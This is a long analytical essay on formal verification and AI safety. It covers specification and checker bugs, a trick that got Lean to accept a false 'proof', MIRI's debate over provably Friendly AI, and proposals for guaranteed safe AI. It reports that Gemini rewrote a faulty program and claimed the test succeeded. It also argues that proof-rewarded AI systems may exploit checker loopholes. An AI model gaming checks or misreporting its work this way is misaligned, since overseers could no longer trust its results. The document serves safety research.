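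It can be hard even to recognise that a specification is wrong. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's servers correctly ignored the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification because the specification had never required it. Without the feature, a bank's system could make the same payment twice. The developers knew about the omission but did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

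One of lean-zip's main theorems has a similar gap. It states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, which would also be true of a program that never compressed anything. The gap is harmless in lean-zip because other proofs in the project cover the compression format, but a reader who saw only that theorem could easily overestimate how much it proves.

Even when the specification and proof are correct, an assumption about the software's surroundings can be false. CompCert's PowerPC bugs arose because the formal description of the processor omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. Its author had expected the next tool in the chain to reject larger numbers, and it did, so these bugs caused an error message instead of a wrong program. In Verdi, a function that the Coq proof assistant had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed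 when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not taken memory limits into account.

Claude also found that lean-zip relied on a false assumption about Lean itself. Every compiled Lean program relies on a runtime, C++ code that handles tasks such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. But a 64-bit number cannot exceed 2^64 − 1, and larger sums start again from zero. If a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read the whole file into them. Attackers commonly exploit errors of this kind to take control of a machine. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out.

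seL4's developers publish a list of their assumptions, so reviewers know where to look. The release notes for version 16.0.0 describe a crash that also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is done correctly. Anthropic later audited the kernel and reported security issues, which the developers fixed in version 17.0.0. When they announced that release, they thanked Anthropic for strengthening the parts "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about".

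### When the checker is wrong

Checkers are programs too, and they have bugs. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's report only as far as the line that counted errors. If the prover crashed, that line could still show zero errors, and the tool would miss the crash reported on the next line. It would then approve any program, even one that asserted something plainly false. Fonseca and colleagues noticed the bug when a mismatched library crashed the prover that came with IronFleet.

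In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long, as it reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The trick used a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The firm used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including false ones.

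This bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check. Exploiting it required an optional command that makes Lean trust its compiler as well, and anyone who listed the axioms behind the theorem would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. To guard against bugs in the kernel itself, people have written several independent kernels, and a slide presentation by Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean. A false proof would have to pass every kernel that a careful user ran.

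An honest mathematician would hardly ever ask for a byte at such a position, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted would look for this kind of oddity, and AI systems rewarded for accepted proofs may do the same. The essay *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, published in January 2026, makes this argument in a section headed *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. It notes that users of Agda, another proof assistant, had filed 83 reports about proofs of false statements, nine of which were still open. In the proof assistant ACL2, a user can mark a section of code as trusted and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

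The essay also raises the concern that a proof may be correct but irrelevant. In an experiment for the essay, an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the new version and reported success. A model that proves theorems could likewise rewrite a faulty program and prove the new version correct. A proof checker would accept the proof because the theorem about the rewritten program would be true.

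The authors are still optimistic enough to work on using proofs for AI security. They expect progress to come mainly from better ways to work out what people want a program to do and to check that the specification matches, along with more robust checkers. One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort, not any deep difficulty, and later pointed to a new Lean tool designed to withstand deliberate cheating. That reader also writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them will at least be honest mistakes.

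## Friendly AI: what the post meant for MIRI and how readers answered

Muehlhauser applied his argument to his own institute, MIRI, in a long footnote. He wrote that its staff try to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because so many people take them to promise a 100% guarantee. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but Muehlhauser could not find a place where Yudkowsky had used those words. He thought that if Yudkowsky had used them, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world.

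An AI that rewrites its own code illustrates the difference. Suppose its goal sits in one part of the program, and the AI may replace any other part with something faster. Its programmers might prove that no replacement can alter the goal. This proof is about code, which computer chips run predictably enough to make the proof useful, but it would hold even if the goal were terrible. To prove that the AI will never harm anybody, the programmers would also need formal descriptions of people, of harm and of everything the AI might affect.

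On 16 October 2014 Muehlhauser added to the post several passages that a reader had pointed out to him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he imagined programmers creating a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and wrote that he could see no other way to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI. The December passage fits Muehlhauser's guess, since it concerns how an AI changes itself. But it also gave critics some reason to think MIRI considered proof essential.

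### Ten thousand self-modifications

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because an AI might rewrite itself many times, and any rewrite could permanently warp its goals. "Each self modification is a potentially critical failure," he said on 27 October 2013, less than four weeks after the post, in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He and Muehlhauser were answering questions from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

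To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI changes itself 10,000 times, and each change carries an independent 0.1% risk of disaster. The chance that every change goes well is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.005%. Now suppose the AI makes a change only after proving it safe, and there is a 5% risk that the axioms or the specification behind all the proofs are wrong. If they are right, every change goes well, so the AI has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster whether it makes 10,000 changes or a million.

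The comparison depends on several assumptions. A constant 0.1% risk means the AI never gets better at checking its own changes. If the risk halved with each change, the total would stay below 0.2% no matter how many changes the AI made. The risks also might not be independent. If the AI vetted every change with the same tests, a blind spot in the tests would affect all the changes, much as a wrong axiom would. Finally, the comparison assumes that nobody can undo a bad change.

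Finally, it assumes that the AI can find the proofs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2005 that no known algorithm could prove a chip design correct within the age of the universe, but that machines can verify such a proof if humans choose the intermediate steps. He hoped that a future AI would reason at least as efficiently as a human mathematician and could find such proofs for its own rewrites. AI agents can now write a program and prove it correct, as ten of them did with lean-zip, so this assumption looks much more plausible than it did then.

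It would be hard to do the same job with testing. To keep the total risk of 10,000 changes below 1%, the risk of each must be about one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes roughly three million independent tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real conditions. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He told Steinhardt that he was happy to trust a thousand trials to predict the next draw from the same barrel, but that 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world do not come from the same barrel, especially if the AI has become far more intelligent in between. He did not believe that statistical testing could get a superintelligence even to a 90% chance of working.

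Steinhardt thought this picture of AI was wrong. He did not expect a working system to have one small part that gave good advice 10,000 times and then suddenly ruined everything. He said that almost no decision in a human brain comes from a single place, and that the rest of the brain keeps working if it loses a part. Yudkowsky replied that humans cannot edit their own code. Much of the disagreement is about whether a self-modifying AI would have a single point of failure, and neither man had such an AI to examine.

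MIRI's researchers also ran into a problem in logic. An AI cannot foresee every proof its successor will find, so it needs a general reason to trust them, such as "if my successor proves an action is safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I can prove *A*, then *A* is true" only when it can already prove *A*. A successor with the same axioms can prove the same things, so the AI cannot prove the general rule for it. The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be weaker than the one before.

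MIRI (2016) described a partial way round this while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues had developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner that uses it can believe that if its future self is confident of *A*, then *A* is probably true. This avoids the contradiction but reintroduces some uncertainty at each step, which Yudkowsky had hoped to prevent.

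### "It definitely won't work"

Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's message about something as complex as Friendly AI was "If we prove it correct, it might work." The rest of the post supports this claim. The message continues, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." He offers no argument for this second claim, and it is false of ordinary software, since programmers sorted lists successfully for years without proving anything about their programs.

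The slogan also fits poorly with the rest of the post. Just before it, Muehlhauser writes that proofs give people "more confidence than we could otherwise have", which implies that some confidence is possible without a proof. The word "definitely" is odd too, because the post explains why nobody can be certain.

Yudkowsky's 2008 remark suggests a defence of the slogan. If Friendly AI is a very narrow target, programmers are unlikely to hit it by luck, and those who understood their design well enough to hit it on purpose could perhaps prove something about it. The invented figures above also make "definitely" seem roughly right, since an AI that relied on unproved changes had only a 0.005% chance of avoiding disaster. But that result assumed a 0.1% risk per change, and with a risk of one in a million, the same AI would have a 99% chance without any proofs. The slogan therefore depends on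 how risky unproved changes are, and Muehlhauser gives no evidence about that.

Muehlhauser weakens the slogan further in a footnote. He writes that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AGI, or think it would necessarily need to. Early AGIs might have several layers, with only the top control layer designed to allow formal proofs. In a delivery robot, for instance, the top layer might choose where to go while lower layers recognise objects and turn the wheels. Engineers could try to prove that the top layer never chooses a route it has recorded as blocked. But the robot might still drive into a glass door if the lower layers failed to detect it, like the car with mud on its sensor.

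Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the conversation with Open Philanthropy. Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system that learned statistically, like a neural network, into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system didn't decide how to act. He was much more nervous about parts that choose actions, especially if those actions include changing the AI itself.

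Muehlhauser was more moderate in that conversation than in his slogan. He compared building a Friendly AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause faults. Steinhardt did not think the comparison applied to more complicated environments. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need much more work, but he said that work would include testing.

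### What readers objected to

Few people seem to have answered the post directly. The fullest known discussion of it came ten months later, in August 2014, in a LessWrong thread about the best arguments against MIRI. One reader wrote that MIRI intended to build a provably friendly AI, which would require a perfect formal definition of friendliness and then a proof, and that people were unlikely to complete either without error. The reader added that all of MIRI's public research seemed to concern formal proof, and saw nothing on testing, confining an AI, fail-safe mechanisms or estimating the probability of failure.

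Someone replied by citing Muehlhauser's post and asking people to stop repeating the claim. Someone writing on MIRI's behalf explained that the researchers used logic because it let them build toy models of problems that AGI would raise. Testing and failure analysis require knowing more about a system than anyone knew about AGI. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about research topics, because a mathematician may study self-trust in a simple logical system without expecting a real AI to consist of theorems.

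Another reader suspected that MIRI had changed its story, first saying that a self-improving AI must be provably right on the first try and then, after criticism, that proofs were just a way to study toy models. The reader thought it would be a strange coincidence if the new reason justified exactly the same research. The MIRI representative asked where anyone at MIRI had made the original claim, and pointed out that nobody could write a specification that included the entire universe. None of the bold statements the reader had quoted mentioned proof, including one about saving humanity with "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement".

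The passages that Muehlhauser added to his footnote two months later would have supported the critic's case better. They show that in 2008 Yudkowsky saw no way to create a Friendly AI except through self-modifications that were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. This is a weaker requirement than a proof that the whole AI will behave well, so MIRI could truthfully deny that it had promised such a proof. But the 2014 account, which is about toy models and general insight, leaves out how central Yudkowsky once thought proof would be to the finished machine.

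A third complaint was that the disclaimer about "provably Friendly" appeared only in footnote 7, where someone who read just the main text would miss it. This is only partly fair, because Muehlhauser says plainly in the main text that these approaches do not offer 100% guarantees. However, he mentions only in the footnote that MIRI's own staff avoid the phrase.

Other readers discussed whether MIRI's approach could work. One argued that programmers can try as often as they like to make an AI intelligent but get only one try at making it friendly, so an AI with a fixed, explicit goal would need the right goal from the start. This reader preferred an AI that learned. It might begin by recognising pictures of smiles, discover that smiles usually mean happy people, and revise its goal until it reached something like "do what we mean". Another reader added that a fixed goal would remove the option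 of telling the AI to stop doing something because it isn't nice.

The MIRI representative said again that "provably friendly" misdescribed what the institute thought possible, and recommended the section on indirect normativity in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Indirect normativity replaces a finished list of values with a procedure the AI uses to work out what people would want. This shortens the specification, but somebody still has to specify the procedure correctly. The smile-learning AI has the same difficulty, since its designers must make sure it revises its goal towards happiness rather than more pictures of smiles.

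The representative wrote that MIRI wanted "a sufficient guarantee of stably friendly behavior" before taking an irreversible step, and did not expect ever to have a definite proof, but that proofs of particular internal properties would give more assurance than people would otherwise have. One reader asked whether "otherwise" meant with nothing or with informal methods. That may be the best question in the thread, because although a proof plus testing is at least as good as testing alone, a researcher who spends five years on a proof cannot spend them on better tests. Muehlhauser's post does not compare these two uses of a researcher's time.

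### From proof to understanding

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director, answered some of this in the summer of 2015, when MIRI published an account of its approach. He wrote that "extensive testing is essential, but not sufficient", and used a 2002 experiment to explain why. Bird and Layzell had let a program evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One resulting circuit used the board's tracks as a radio receiver, which picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. It did not use the board's capacitors, which a human designer would have relied on.

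Soares pointed out that the researchers would never have noticed this possibility if they had tested their method on a virtual board that included only what seemed relevant. A proof has the same limitation, since a theorem about circuits on the virtual board would not cover radio waves. The example therefore counts against relying on formal models as much as against relying on tests.

Soares's remedy was to understand how an AI searches for solutions and why it should find only acceptable ones. MIRI therefore looked for problems that nobody could solve even in a much easier form. One was how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Even with such a computer, nobody knew how to make it find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, or keep track of them when it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI wanted to find the missing concepts,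 much as Claude Shannon worked out how a computer could play perfect chess decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion with a more practical method.

A commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought this reflected an outdated desire for exact answers. He argued that modern AI relies on approximations too complicated to analyse formally, so researchers should test safety on childlike AGIs and propagate the safest designs as they grow more capable. Soares replied that exact solutions were "clearly off the table". But he said researchers had once handled uncertainty with ad hoc rules too, until probability theory gave them better tools, and he expected that similar tools were still missing.

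By 2016, MIRI's staff were sceptical that much could be proved about a finished AI. In the question session, Soares referred to Muehlhauser and said that MIRI was not really researching "provable AI", and that he was not sure what the term meant. He doubted that anyone building AGI would be able to prove anything substantial about how well it would work in practice, though he expected some decent statistical guarantees. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, called "proven" solutions unrealistic. Another answer was that the main challenge is design, meaning working out what properties a safe system should have.

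Yudkowsky lowered the bar much further in 2022. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he did not think that researchers were on course to achieve even that. When he called alignment lethally difficult, he was not asking for "provable" alignment or for certainty that an AI would not kill everyone. In 2013 he had talked about 99.99999%. He accepted the lower figure because he thought the alternatives were worse, not because he had come to think it was safe.

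In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. One of its aims was to make an international agreement between major governments more likely.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

By then other people had taken up the idea of proof, and some promised more than MIRI had. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro called mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool. They wrote that an AI, no matter how intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible". They wanted hardware that would run an AGI only if the AGI came with a proof that it met certain requirements, such as never lying, escaping or inventing bioweapons.

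They answered the objection that nobody understands what happens inside a neural network by arguing that researchers were learning to interpret networks, and could then turn what a network had learned into a formal representation people can reason about. They also wanted to build safety into the physical, digital and social infrastructure around an AGI, since its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions.

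Their slogan about the impossible is true only if the hardware and the world match the model used in the proof. Muehlhauser's doubts about specifications and proofs also apply to it. The requirement "never invents bioweapons" is easy to write in English, but a proof needs a definition that separates a weapon from a vaccine ingredient.

Dickson focused on the physical world in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He wrote that when people model real systems in advance, they treat the results as estimates, not guarantees. He would have found the case for formal methods much more reasonable if its supporters had claimed only to produce rough failure rates. But an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is far less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Proving the guarantee would require a model that predicts what any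 new DNA sequence would do in a human body.

A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thought it feasible to prove that a program will withstand attacks, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program threatens nothing else, the reader argued, requires describing every way its actions might harm the rest of the world. The reader gave the example of a database attack that consists entirely of normal-looking requests. A proof that the program sends only normal requests would not rule out this attack.

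Dickson's criticism is sound against anyone who promises a zero failure rate, but weaker against Muehlhauser, who never promised one. If a proof removed every software fault from the DNA machine, the remaining risk would come from the biology, and people could concentrate on that.

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, made the model of the world central to its plans. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, its programme director David Dalrymple proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, and wrote that the combination "may be the answer". This approach makes explicit the assumptions about an AI's surroundings that Muehlhauser left out. Other scientists can then criticise and correct the model, although a proof that uses it will still be only as good as the model.

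Omohundro defended the stronger position in comments on LessWrong, where he wrote that the approach he and Tegmark had outlined "is not optional". He argued that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system has. If that were right, it would lend some support to MIRI's old slogan, because an AI that could not be proved safe would not be safe.

But the theorem covers only statements that follow from the axioms, and a system can be safe without its safety following from them. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open a dam if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the dam stays shut. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can use consistent axioms of this kind to prove that they are consistent, so nobody can use them to prove that the dam will stay shut. Adding their consistency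 as a new axiom helps with this program, but someone could write another that searches the enlarged set. Even where a proof exists, it may be far too long to find. A device with 300 on-off switches has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could prove it safe by checking them one at a time.

Omohundro's other, better argument is that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Designers who make a system safe on purpose should know why it is safe, and they may be able to turn part of that knowledge into a proof. But some of that knowledge will come from experiments, just as an engineer's calculations for a bridge rely on tests of the steel.
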